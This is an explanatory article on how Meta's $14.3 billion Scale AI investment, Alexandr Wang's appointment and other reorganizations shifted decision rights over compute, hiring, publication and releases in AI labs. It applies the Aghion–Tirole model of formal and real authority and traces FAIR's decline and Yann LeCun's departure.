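# How large investments and senior hires change leadership and researcher autonomy in AI labs

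## Who decides what in an AI lab

Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers need more computing power than most organizations can pay for, so a large investment or a new chief can change who directs the research. Meta made both changes in June 2025, when it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. After the reorganization, he reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

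Decision rights, meaning who has the power to settle a given question, are a better guide to how much LeCun lost by that than the reporting line, the chain of managers from a researcher up to the chief executive. A researcher can get a new manager and keep the same decision rights, working exactly as before, or keep the same manager and lose computing power to another team.

Who decides also depends on whether a lab is part of a larger company. Meta's AI groups and Google DeepMind are divisions of large companies, whose executives can reorganize them at will. OpenAI and Anthropic developed as separate companies that get money and computing power from larger ones. Outsiders can influence these labs only through shares, contracts or the labs' dependence on their resources.

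### Five decisions

Research autonomy here means researchers' freedom to choose their problems and methods, obtain resources for them and publish the results. In 1984 work summarized in the textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation*, Bailyn distinguished strategic autonomy, the freedom to set one's own research agenda, from operational autonomy, the freedom to pursue a given agenda in one's own way. Companies often grant researchers operational autonomy but set the agenda themselves. In an AI lab, five decisions largely determine how much of each kind a researcher has.

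Researchers and team leaders usually choose which problems to work on, within themes that the head of the lab sets. At OpenAI, people very low in the hierarchy have made this choice, according to French-Owen, a former engineer there. French-Owen recalled in *Reflections on OpenAI*, on calv.info, that small groups started projects without asking permission, and that three or four prototypes of the coding agent Codex were circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. The head of Codex advised treating each researcher as a "mini-executive". When French-Owen asked for the next quarter's roadmap, the answer was that none existed, which Gizmodo also reported. A plan that names projects where there was none before, or a memo that gives a group a new purpose, would therefore be evidence that someone else now chooses the problems, and the closure of a team would be stronger evidence.

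Senior management controls compute allocation, the division of a lab's computing power among its teams, nearly everywhere, because every team draws on the same chips. Public announcements are a poor record of these allocations. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed each quarter. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. A better record would show how much computing power a team actually received each quarter and name the person who could change that amount.

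Labs seldom disclose who approves a hire. Typically, a team leader picks candidates, while executives control the number of positions and the most expensive offers. Organization charts help only a little. *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, a chart by Mann and Huang last updated in January 2026, placed nearly 30 people directly under Wang, who reported to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The chart identifies the managers but does not show whether any of them could recruit without permission. Better evidence would be a case in which a leader was brought in over the existing team's objections, or a team leader lost the power to fill a vacancy.

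Decisions about publication are the best documented. Most labs have a publication review, the internal approval that a paper, model or code needs before release, and its rules can change even when managers don't. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) recounts a 2025 Financial Times report, based on the word of seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting. *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (Slashdot, 2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and of researchers often having to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved to appear. An embargo's length and start date make it possible to compare the new rules with earlier ones.

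Counting papers is easier but less informative. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and reports a decline in the share of empirical papers with an industry author. It also raises the possibility that the work companies still submit is essentially academic or no longer gives them a competitive edge. The number of papers could fall because publication rules became stricter, staff moved to product work, or the people who liked to publish left. It could also stay steady even if a company banned publication of its most interesting results.

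Executives responsible for products usually set product deadlines, and researchers are then asked to drop one project and finish another. The power to approve a release is separate from the power to set its date. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases. A lab with such a forum can in principle hold a model back even when someone else wants it released by a certain date. Launches that researchers wanted to delay are useful evidence, because their outcomes show who prevailed. One executive may also hold several of these powers. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, oversaw its consumer and enterprise product teams as well as its major infrastructure projects. That position gave him influence over both schedules and the supply of chips.

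### The right to decide and the power to decide

Even a complete list of who holds which right would leave out who actually controls each decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to differences in information. A superior who can overrule a subordinate will usually refrain if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too different, because overruling without that knowledge risks a worse choice.

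The model behind this has a manager and a researcher who must choose one project from several, without knowing at the start what any of them is worth. The manager finds out with probability E and the researcher with probability e, and each can raise the odds by working harder at it. The manager's favorite project is worth B to her. The researcher's favorite is worth only αB to her on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If she holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

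E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of finding out).

The first term covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers cases where she does not but the researcher does, and she approves his proposal.

Suppose a product executive takes over a team that develops training methods. She may cancel any project, but she has the time and background to judge only one proposal in ten (E = 0.1), while the team's researcher works out the right answer eight times in ten. She makes her own choice in 10% of cases and approves what the researcher wants in 72% (0.9 × 0.8). In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough and nothing starts. If an experienced researcher who can judge half the proposals replaces her, the share approved on the team researcher's word alone drops to 40%, even if he works as hard as before. He probably won't, because the return on his effort is proportional to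 1 − E, the chance that nobody overrules him.

A manager who knows less about research may leave researchers freer. This contradicts the usual reading of the Meta case. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, quoted LeCun as saying that Wang had "no experience with research", which on this theory is a reason to expect more approvals without scrutiny. Wang's many direct reports are another reason, since Aghion and Tirole found that a superior with many subordinates monitors each one less. In their model, urgency also reduces scrutiny, because the manager stops checking and approves sooner when a product's life is shorter.

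There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this result to AI labs. The result depends on the manager preferring the researcher's project to no project, and an executive who considers a whole line of research a dead end does not have that preference. The model also treats the work of different subordinates as independent, whereas teams in an AI lab compete for the same chips. An executive can reject one team's request for computing power without understanding it, simply because they prefer another team's. Formal authority is therefore likely to matter most in allocating compute, and much less in choosing methods within a project that already has its chips.

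Companies have their own reasons to give researchers autonomy. Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020) argued in *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development* that autonomy lets the people who understand a problem make the decisions about it and makes them work harder. An employer that withdraws autonomy risks losing these benefits, but may still decide that doing so is worthwhile.

Real authority is hard to measure from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggested using questionnaires, examining whom past decisions benefited, and counting how often superiors overrule their staff. They warned that the count misleads when people stop proposing things they expect to be rejected. If an AI lab's leaders never reject a proposal, its researchers may have a lot of freedom, or they may have learned not to ask.

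### What an investor can obtain

Investors get their influence from shares, contracts and, in this industry, supplying chips. Ordinary shares carry votes to elect directors, while a non-voting stake gives part ownership without those votes. A board seat brings a vote on budgets and strategy, while an observer can attend board meetings but cannot vote. A veto allows its holder to block listed acts, such as a sale of the company. Consultation rights require a lab to listen to an investor's views or give it notice, and exclusivity clauses prevent the lab from dealing with the investor's rivals.

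The best public evidence of which of these the big investors have is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain contracts and internal documents on three partnerships. The publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The companies' submissions end in September 2024, and staff redacted or aggregated much of the detail, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding concerns. The commission voted to release the report on January 17, 2025. Ferguson (2025) agreed only in part, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined.

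The partnerships gave cloud companies modest conventional control over AI labs. According to public reporting cited by FTC staff, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024, and one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. The staff's summary of findings lists board seats and consultation rights as possible channels of influence and does not mention vetoes. Staff added that the use of these rights varied, as did their potential to affect daily operations. One partnership gave the cloud company input on a subject that staff blacked out, so readers of the published text cannot rule out input on something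 closer to research direction.

The commercial terms had more influence on the five decisions. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud, which gives an investor with no vote some control over release dates. The labs also promised to spend much of the money with the investor that supplied it. Anthropic, by public accounts, agreed to buy $4 billion of Amazon's cloud services over five years. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving its systems across 17 months later. A lab in that position cannot easily switch providers. This dependence affects how much computing power the lab has and which type of chip it uses, but as far as the published terms show, the lab's own executives still decided how to divide that computing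 power among research teams.

An investment can also reduce the autonomy of researchers at the company that makes it. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. If an internal team hopes to train its own large model, such a decision can limit its compute and its choice of problems.

### Four events that look alike

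News reports often use "investment", "acquisition" and "hire" loosely for deals with different consequences for the people inside the lab.

| Event | What the paying or reorganizing company obtains | Where the researchers end up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority investment | Shares, plus any rights the contract grants | Same employer, same managers | Amazon and Anthropic |
| License-and-hire deal | A license to a start-up's technology, and its leaders as employees | Those who move join the larger company; the others stay at the start-up | Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 |
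| Full acquisition | Ownership, and with it formal authority over the lab | Same lab, new owner | Google and DeepMind, 2014 |
| Internal reorganization | No new rights; executives redistribute those they hold | Same employer, often new managers | Meta's AI groups, 2025 |

A license-and-hire deal may change more reporting lines than a minority investment many times its size, even though the buyer never owns the start-up. For example, Inflection's former chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI and reported directly to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. An acquisition, by contrast, may change very little for years if the new owner does not use its formal authority.

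In 2025 Meta bought a stake in Scale and hired its founder. Meta's *Alexandr Wang* describes him as the company's first-ever Chief AI Officer. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes how Meta also closed its existing AGI department and organized its AI staff into four teams, one of them LeCun's research group, FAIR. The stake gave Scale no rights over Meta. Wang's authority over LeCun came from the appointment and the reorganization, both of which Zuckerberg could have ordered without buying anything. In the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, the lab whose autonomy is in question received the investment, whereas Meta was the investor.

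For that reason, Meta's case alone cannot show whether investment or a new leader changes who makes decisions. Some other labs took billions while their founders stayed in charge, and Alibaba's Qwen team received a senior hire with no outside investor. Google reorganized DeepMind after owning it for years. If researchers lose control over the same decisions wherever a new leader arrives, with or without an investment, the leader is the likelier cause. If they lose that control in labs that had neither, another factor is involved.

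As AI research grew more valuable, executives had more reason to take decisions back from researchers, whether or not their lab had a new investor or senior hire. Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules eleven years after Google bought it. By then, according to a Financial Times report quoted on Slashdot, it had become central to its parent company's effort to make money from AI. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of delegation, in which a superior first hands over the decisions that matter little to her and keeps those with a lot of money at stake.

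## Meta's investment in Scale AI and the new chain of command

Meta announced its deal with Scale on June 12, 2025, two months after its Llama 4 models received a lukewarm response. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Meta took 49% of Scale, which stayed independent and was valued at more than $29 billion, and that the two firms agreed to do much more business together. Wang moved to Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became its interim chief executive. Scale had roughly 1,500 employees, and only a small number were expected to follow Wang, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

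### What Meta paid and what it got

Published figures for the price range from $13.8 billion to $15 billion, mostly because of rounding and accounting. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put the investment at $14.35 billion, which most news reports shortened to $14.3 billion. That matches 49% of Scale's $29.2 billion valuation. The higher figures came from people who spoke to reporters around the time of the negotiations. Verdict repeated an earlier figure of $14.8 billion, and Axios's sources said "around $15 billion".

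The lowest figure is Meta's own. In its accounts for the second quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion "out of the total consideration" as a shareholding. Meta does not explain in the note what the remaining half billion or so paid for, but it may have been compensation for the people who moved. VectorShift's summary of Meta's earnings call gives $15.1 billion, but that covers all the stakes in private companies that Meta bought in the quarter.

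Little of this money was meant for Scale's own work. According to Wilson Sonsini, Scale planned to distribute the proceeds to its shareholders and holders of vested equity. The payment therefore resembled a buyout for Scale's investors, even though they kept their shares.

Meta's investment gave it no voting power in Scale, which a Scale spokesperson confirmed at the time, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Meta also told its shareholders that it did not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. Scale's founder, however, took charge of Meta's AI research.

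Wang may also have left Scale with more formal authority over the company than he had as its chief executive. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported that Meta would give the voting rights on its 49% stake to Wang, who had not previously controlled the company. The report relies on one unnamed source who spoke before the deal closed, so it is weak evidence of the final terms.

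Meta could still influence Scale without votes. One of Scale's directors now worked for Zuckerberg, and Meta was already among Scale's largest customers. According to Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset*, Meta agreed to spend dramatically more with Scale, and Scale expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to take their business elsewhere. Losing them would make Scale more dependent on Meta. Droege denied that Meta had any special position and told Bloomberg that there was "no preferential access" (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). But his statement concerns how Scale treats its customers, and Scale could treat them all alike while still depending on Meta's business.

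### From Llama 4 to four groups

Zuckerberg had begun to make AI decisions himself before Wang arrived. Newcomer reported that Zuckerberg broke up the AI division's structure after Llama 4 and met the team regularly to follow its progress. Meta had previewed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025 but still had not released it in June.

Researchers had started leaving even earlier. Fortune (2025) listed three who had left a year before the deal to found Yutori, an AI agent start-up, and Boris Cherny, who went to Anthropic and created its coding tool Claude Code. Any estimate of how many people left Meta after June 2025 because of Wang's appointment has to exclude those who would have left anyway.

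*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts Zuckerberg and Wang's story of how their partnership began. In April 2025 Zuckerberg was asking people for advice and called Wang, who was still running Scale. Zuckerberg remembers the call lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang argued that Meta needed exceptional people but not many of them, and that it should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg and Wang told this story on a podcast 18 months later, in the week Meta released a new model, so it probably makes the plan look neater than it was. Still, the later reorganization follows the memo closely. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Wang had some real authority over Meta's AI plans before he had any formal authority there.

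Zuckerberg gave Wang formal authority in a memo to staff on June 30, 2025. According to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025), he put Meta's model-building, product and research teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with a new lab for the next generation of models, and made Wang chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would lead the division with Wang and take charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also listed 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Friedman was a longtime investor in Scale, so both of the division's new leaders had ties to the same supplier.

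In July Meta appointed Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI, as the division's chief scientist. Then in August Wang divided the division into four groups:

- TBD Lab, short for "to be determined", trains Meta's large language models. Wang leads it himself, as Capital Brief reported.
- FAIR, the older research lab, was to supply ideas for TBD Lab's models.
- Products and Applied Research went to Friedman and Daniel Gross, who had run the start-up Safe Superintelligence.
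- An infrastructure group went to Aparna Ramani, a Meta vice president.

The heads of all four groups reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). Friedman, whom Zuckerberg had introduced in June as Wang's partner, now reported to Wang. The table shows the reporting lines side by side, with an arrow from each manager to the people they manage.

| Period | Chain of command |
|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | Zuckerberg → Chris Cox, chief product officer → LeCun. Rob Fergus had just returned to run FAIR, which he and LeCun had founded. |
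| After August 2025 | Zuckerberg → Wang → the heads of the four groups. LeCun and Zhao also reported to Wang. |
| From March 2026 | Zuckerberg → Wang → Meta Superintelligence Labs. Separately, Zuckerberg → Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer → Maher Saba → Applied AI Engineering. |

The August arrangement gave Wang two roles that can conflict. As head of the division, he could settle disputes among its groups, and as head of TBD Lab, he led one of the groups competing for chips and staff. Meta does not publish how it divides computing power among its AI teams, so outsiders cannot check how he used that position.

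Other evidence suggests that Meta favored TBD Lab. In his August memo, which TechYes quoted, Wang wrote that Meta would feed many of FAIR's ideas into "the larger model runs conducted by TBD Lab". Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that Meta kept hiring for TBD Lab in October 2025 while cutting several hundred jobs in its AI unit. A researcher at Meta who wanted to test an idea at the largest scale now needed TBD Lab to take it up. This gave TBD Lab real authority over research direction, even if no manager ever told anyone at FAIR which problems to study.

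### The pay offers

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting for the new division himself, partly at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. So of the five decisions that determine a researcher's autonomy, hiring most clearly moved to the top of the company.

Meta offered recruits large sums, but few of the figures are certain. Fortune reported in August 2025 that some recruits had received offers of more than $100 million, typically spread over several years. In June, Goldman had called offers of that size "rumored". Neither account supports the popular claim that Meta paid each recruit $100 million on signing.

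The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta publicly called the report inaccurate. Tulloch later joined Meta, but neither side has published the terms.

Even the lower figures created two classes of researcher in one division. The chief executive courted the newcomers in person and every rival would readily hire them, so they have more power than their colleagues to bargain over chips and projects. The new structure may have reduced the autonomy of researchers already at Meta and increased that of the newcomers, and an average across the division would hide both changes.

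### Did a new engineering unit sideline Wang?

In March 2026 Meta created a second AI organization and did not put Wang in charge of it. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* summarized an internal memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, would lead the unit and report to Bosworth. One of its teams would build interfaces and tools, and another would handle tasks, data collection and evaluations. Together they would run a "data engine" to speed up improvements to the models that Wang's division trains.

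Within days, some news sites presented this as a loss of power for Wang. Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg just posted a totally normal and fine photo* traced the story to a Times of India headline suggesting that Zuckerberg might be done with Wang, which spread on Reddit and to other sites. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* reported that Wang had lost direct control of engineering teams, data pipelines and two models code-named Avocado and Mango, and that researchers who had worked under him now reported to other executives. According to *Meta Shuts Down Rumors Mark Zuckerberg Sidelined Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang* (Gairola, 2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the sidelining claim "totally false" and said that a major Indian newspaper had corrected a similar story.

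A company would probably deny such a story whether or not it was true, so Wang's position over the following months is better evidence than Stone's denial. If Zuckerberg had pushed him aside, Wang would have lost teams or his say over what the next models should do.

The accounts based on Saba's memos describe a new organization alongside Wang's, which Saba filled with software engineers from across Meta. They do not show Wang losing any teams. The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026) reported that Wang announced at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that health would set Meta's next generation of models apart. His making that announcement suggests that he still had influence over research direction. In July, Zuckerberg praised the "strong new models" from Wang's division on an earnings call, according to a transcript published by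 Meta (2026). In October, Zuckerberg and Wang appeared together on the podcast that Witman described.

Zuckerberg gave Bosworth the work of collecting data and testing models, which is close to Scale's main business, even though Scale's founder, Wang, worked for him. NDTV cited a New York Times report that Wang had been at odds with both Bosworth and Cox. None of this shows why Zuckerberg chose Bosworth. Wang may have lost an argument, or he may have preferred to keep his own division small, as his first memo recommended. Either way, his division came to rely partly on data and evaluations from a unit he did not control. This gave Bosworth some practical control over how fast Wang's models could improve, though Wang's formal authority stayed the same.

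Wang's authority was limited in any case. Zuckerberg took his judgment into account but decided himself how much computing power Meta would buy. According to Witman, Zuckerberg recalled discussing a check for "$100 billion or $200 billion" in late 2025 and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang said that the chief financial officer, Susan Li, took him aside many times at an executive gathering that winter and told him the model had to be good, because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A research chief under that kind of pressure has less room to let people explore, even if he has the formal authority to do so.

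### Engineers without a choice

The clearest loss of autonomy at Meta in 2026 happened in Bosworth's organization. Saba first invited volunteers to join Applied AI Engineering. In April he began requiring people to transfer, and told an employee who asked that "the transfers aren't optional", according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*. He said the unit was among Meta's highest priorities and that the company was moving its strongest talent there. The unit would build tools and tests for AI agents that would eventually do most of the building, testing and shipping of Meta's products, while people monitored the agents.

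Employees could not easily refuse a transfer in April. Meta was preparing layoffs, and anyone who refused would have had reason to worry about losing their job. Meta (2026) later reported that the May 2026 cuts affected about 8,000 people.

By June the unit had about 6,500 people, and Bosworth was apologizing. WIRED's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Admits the Company’s AI Reorg Was ‘Atrocious’* (2026) reported his written admission that Meta had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" and showing people how it would support their careers. The headline is broader than his admission, because he did not concede that the reorganization itself was a mistake. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* noted that the company largely stood by it.

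Meta's executives made some concrete changes as well as apologizing. Saba told the drafted employees that they could take other jobs at Meta if they could find them, which restored part of the choice he had taken away two months earlier. Bosworth promised about 20 employees per manager, according to Analytics Insight's *Meta’s $14B AI Bet Backfires Internally, CTO Admits Communication Failure*. The original plan had allowed up to 50.

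Aghion and Tirole's model implies light supervision in teams of 50. Saba's engineers may have had some freedom in how they did their work, but they could not choose what to work on or, at first, even which organization to work in. The link between large teams and light supervision may also be weakening. Reuters reported that some Reality Labs teams already had fewer managers, who used AI-generated reports to follow the performance of many people at once. Such software makes it easier to check on each subordinate, and the model's prediction depends on how difficult that is.

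The chain of command does not support the Analytics Insight headline, which ties this unrest to Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale. Saba was a longtime lieutenant of Bosworth, who had been at Meta for years, and both worked outside Wang's division. Established executives gave the order that most plainly took choices away from technical staff. Most of those affected were software engineers rather than researchers, so this is only indirect evidence about research autonomy. It does show that Meta's established leaders were willing to reassign thousands of people by memo.

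### Models, departures and Wang's position in late 2026

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg founded the division. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it in the top five on its benchmarks. Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with downloadable weights, followed in August. The Muse app, a personal assistant, came out in the United States on September 8 and reached 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to an estimate Witman cited. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, the division's first model that Meta calls frontier-class.

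This was a recovery after Llama 4, but it is much harder to say how much of it came from the new chain of command, because Meta made other major changes at the same time. It hired new researchers, rebuilt its models from scratch and raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $130 billion and $145 billion, from $72.2 billion the year before. Any of these changes could have produced a better model under the old managers.

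The reorganization also looks more successful because Zuckerberg acted just after an unusually disappointing release, when even an average successor would have looked like progress. The app's downloads are even weaker evidence about research, since Meta can promote a free app to billions of people who already use its other products. And a high ranking would not show that researchers kept their freedom, since a lab can build better models precisely because its leaders stop people from working on anything else.

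The departures are just as hard to interpret. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported on September 9 that Tulloch was leaving, a day after the Muse launch, for which he had delayed his exit. He was one of the best-paid employees in the industry and had worked in TBD Lab, the best-supported group in the company. Pay and privileged access evidently weren't enough to keep him, but Albergotti found his reason for leaving unclear. His wait for the launch suggests an orderly exit more than a quarrel, though it doesn't rule out a quarrel.

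Meta's split with the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that works on AI safety and security, was quicker. They joined in June 2026, and by October 2 Meta was letting them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) puts the interval at four months, although the dates it gives are closer to three. Stone attributed the split to clashing work styles and said that the division remained focused on safety. Only Meta's side is public. A clash of work styles could mean a dispute about how much freedom the newcomers had, or that two groups of engineers got on badly. Either way, the episode shows how little protection a group hire offers, since the recruits gave up an independent company and Meta could end the arrangement a few months later.

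Meanwhile, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, previously at OpenAI, had joined the division in August. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in late November, 17 months after the Scale deal. LeCun had left in November 2025, but Wang had stayed despite rumors of his removal. He still shared control of Meta's AI work with Bosworth, and both depended on Zuckerberg for funding.

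## Publication rules, job cuts and Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

LeCun announced on November 19, 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year (Channels TV, 2025), after working under Wang for only a few months. His research lab, FAIR, had been losing people and influence since at least 2022, three years before Wang came, so Wang's arrival may not be why LeCun left.

### FAIR's early freedom

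LeCun and Zuckerberg founded the lab in December 2013 as Facebook AI Research, and Meta later replaced "Facebook" in the name with "Fundamental". Its mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". By 2025 it had around 1,000 staff and had opened offices in Menlo Park, London, Paris, Montreal and several other cities. Goldman (2025) spoke to seven former Meta employees for a history of the lab, *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*.

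Researchers at FAIR had strategic as well as operational autonomy. One who left in 2021 told Goldman that you could "pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether it concerned robotics, computer vision or speech recognition. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, compared the work to a professor's, with much more computing power and a lot of money. Researchers did not need a product in mind to start a project, though Meta used some of their results to tag friends in photos and to moderate extremist content. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, Landymore reports that LeCun remembered the early company as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche".

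FAIR also gave much of its work away. heise online's *FAIR* lists the widely used neural network framework PyTorch, the computer vision model DINO, and V-JEPA, a model meant to learn how the physical world works without relying on language. All are at least partly free to use.

People who have left a job they loved may remember it as freer than it was, and Falcon called the period a honeymoon. The released software is firmer evidence because anyone can still download it.

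### The decline before the Scale deal

Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs in 2022, and many of its researchers left. The lab regained its standing in February 2023 with Llama, the first freely available language model that could compete with those of OpenAI and Google. Within six months, more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left. Goldman cited a 2023 report in The Information that many of them left because of a fight for computing power with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. Two of them founded the French start-up Mistral AI, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple.

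Both sides in that fight over chips were researchers, so FAIR's staff could evidently lose even when no new investor, outside hire or product executive opposed them. Llama's success had also made the researchers who built it very employable, so some might have left anyway.

Meta had meanwhile set up a separate product group, GenAI, which took over Llama. Goldman credited FAIR with Llama 2, but LeCun wrote on X that GenAI had built every version from Llama 2 onward, as The Decoder reported. By either account, FAIR had lost the company's most important model long before the Scale deal. In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and GenAI in a single group, a move that a former FAIR leader called a "blow". Former employees told Goldman that Meta then shifted resources from exploratory research to product work, and that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta said it does not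 comment on compute allocation.

Joelle Pineau, the vice president who ran FAIR, announced on April 1, 2025, that she would leave at the end of May after eight years at Meta, according to Fortune (2025). GenAI was in charge of Llama 4, which came out a few days later. One former employee told Goldman that FAIR was "dying a slow death". Pineau gave a personal reason for leaving and said that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research.

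LeCun, who ran the lab while Meta looked for her successor, called it "more like a new beginning". He argued that because GenAI now handled products, FAIR could concentrate on what he calls advanced machine intelligence (AMI), meaning systems that understand the world, reason and plan. A lab with no product to deliver can indeed choose its problems more freely, even while it loses chips and prestige. But LeCun was also recruiting a new head for FAIR at the time, so he had reason to sound optimistic when speaking to a reporter.

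Some supporters of the change agreed with its critics about its direction. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, thought industrial labs should work closely with product teams and that it would be "great if FAIR disappears". Another former researcher told Goldman that Google and Microsoft were also pushing people into generative AI, which suggests a cause beyond the actions of Meta's executives.

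By the time Wang arrived, FAIR's researchers had lost computing power and some of their freedom to choose problems, but apparently they could still publish much as before. None of the complaints that Goldman reported in April 2025 concerned permission to publish.

### LeCun's new manager

Meta also chose a new head of FAIR before it hired Wang. Rob Fergus returned to Meta after five years at Google DeepMind to replace Pineau, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. LeCun already reported through the product side of the company, under Cox.

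In July 2025, a month before Wang's reorganization, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) cited one person familiar with the matter, who said that LeCun would remain FAIR's chief scientist but report to Wang. Zhao's appointment that month gave Meta two AI chief scientists, and Zhao's post was closer to the company's main models. Under Wang's August memo, Fergus would handle FAIR's operations and LeCun would lead its long-term research, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo in ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*.

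LeCun's formal position changed little. There was still only one executive between him and Zuckerberg, and Wang did not take a team away from him, because LeCun had given up managing FAIR years earlier. He spent five years as the lab's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, by his own count, as repeated in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

The memo changed FAIR's purpose more than LeCun's rank. It described the lab as an "innovation engine" for Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* In April, LeCun had said FAIR could pursue a long-term goal because another group was handling products. Four months later, Wang expected FAIR to supply ideas to the product group's successor.

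### The extra publication review

In early October 2025, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that FAIR's research would have to go through an additional review before publication. According to six people, some members of FAIR saw the rule as restricting their earlier freedom to share their work outside Meta. Two of the sources also said the changes bothered LeCun so much that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist.

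The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* credited all six people with describing the stricter review, which makes the rule appear to have three times as many sources as it did. It also linked LeCun's thoughts of stepping down partly to Zhao's appointment. If that is right, he was dissatisfied in September with his status as well as the publication rules.

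It is much less clear who had to approve what. The Decoder and heise online both summarized the dispute without naming an approver, a list of restricted topics or a time limit. The extra review may be little more than a quality check if Fergus or another FAIR scientist does it, but if an executive responsible for products does it, the lab has lost a decision it used to make itself. The Information's account suggests commercial motives, because it reported the rule alongside Meta's wish for FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

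A Meta spokesperson answered that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise online. Meta was denying that it had blocked papers, not that it had added a review. A company can require another approval, delay papers for months and discourage researchers from submitting the most valuable ones without ever refusing permission.

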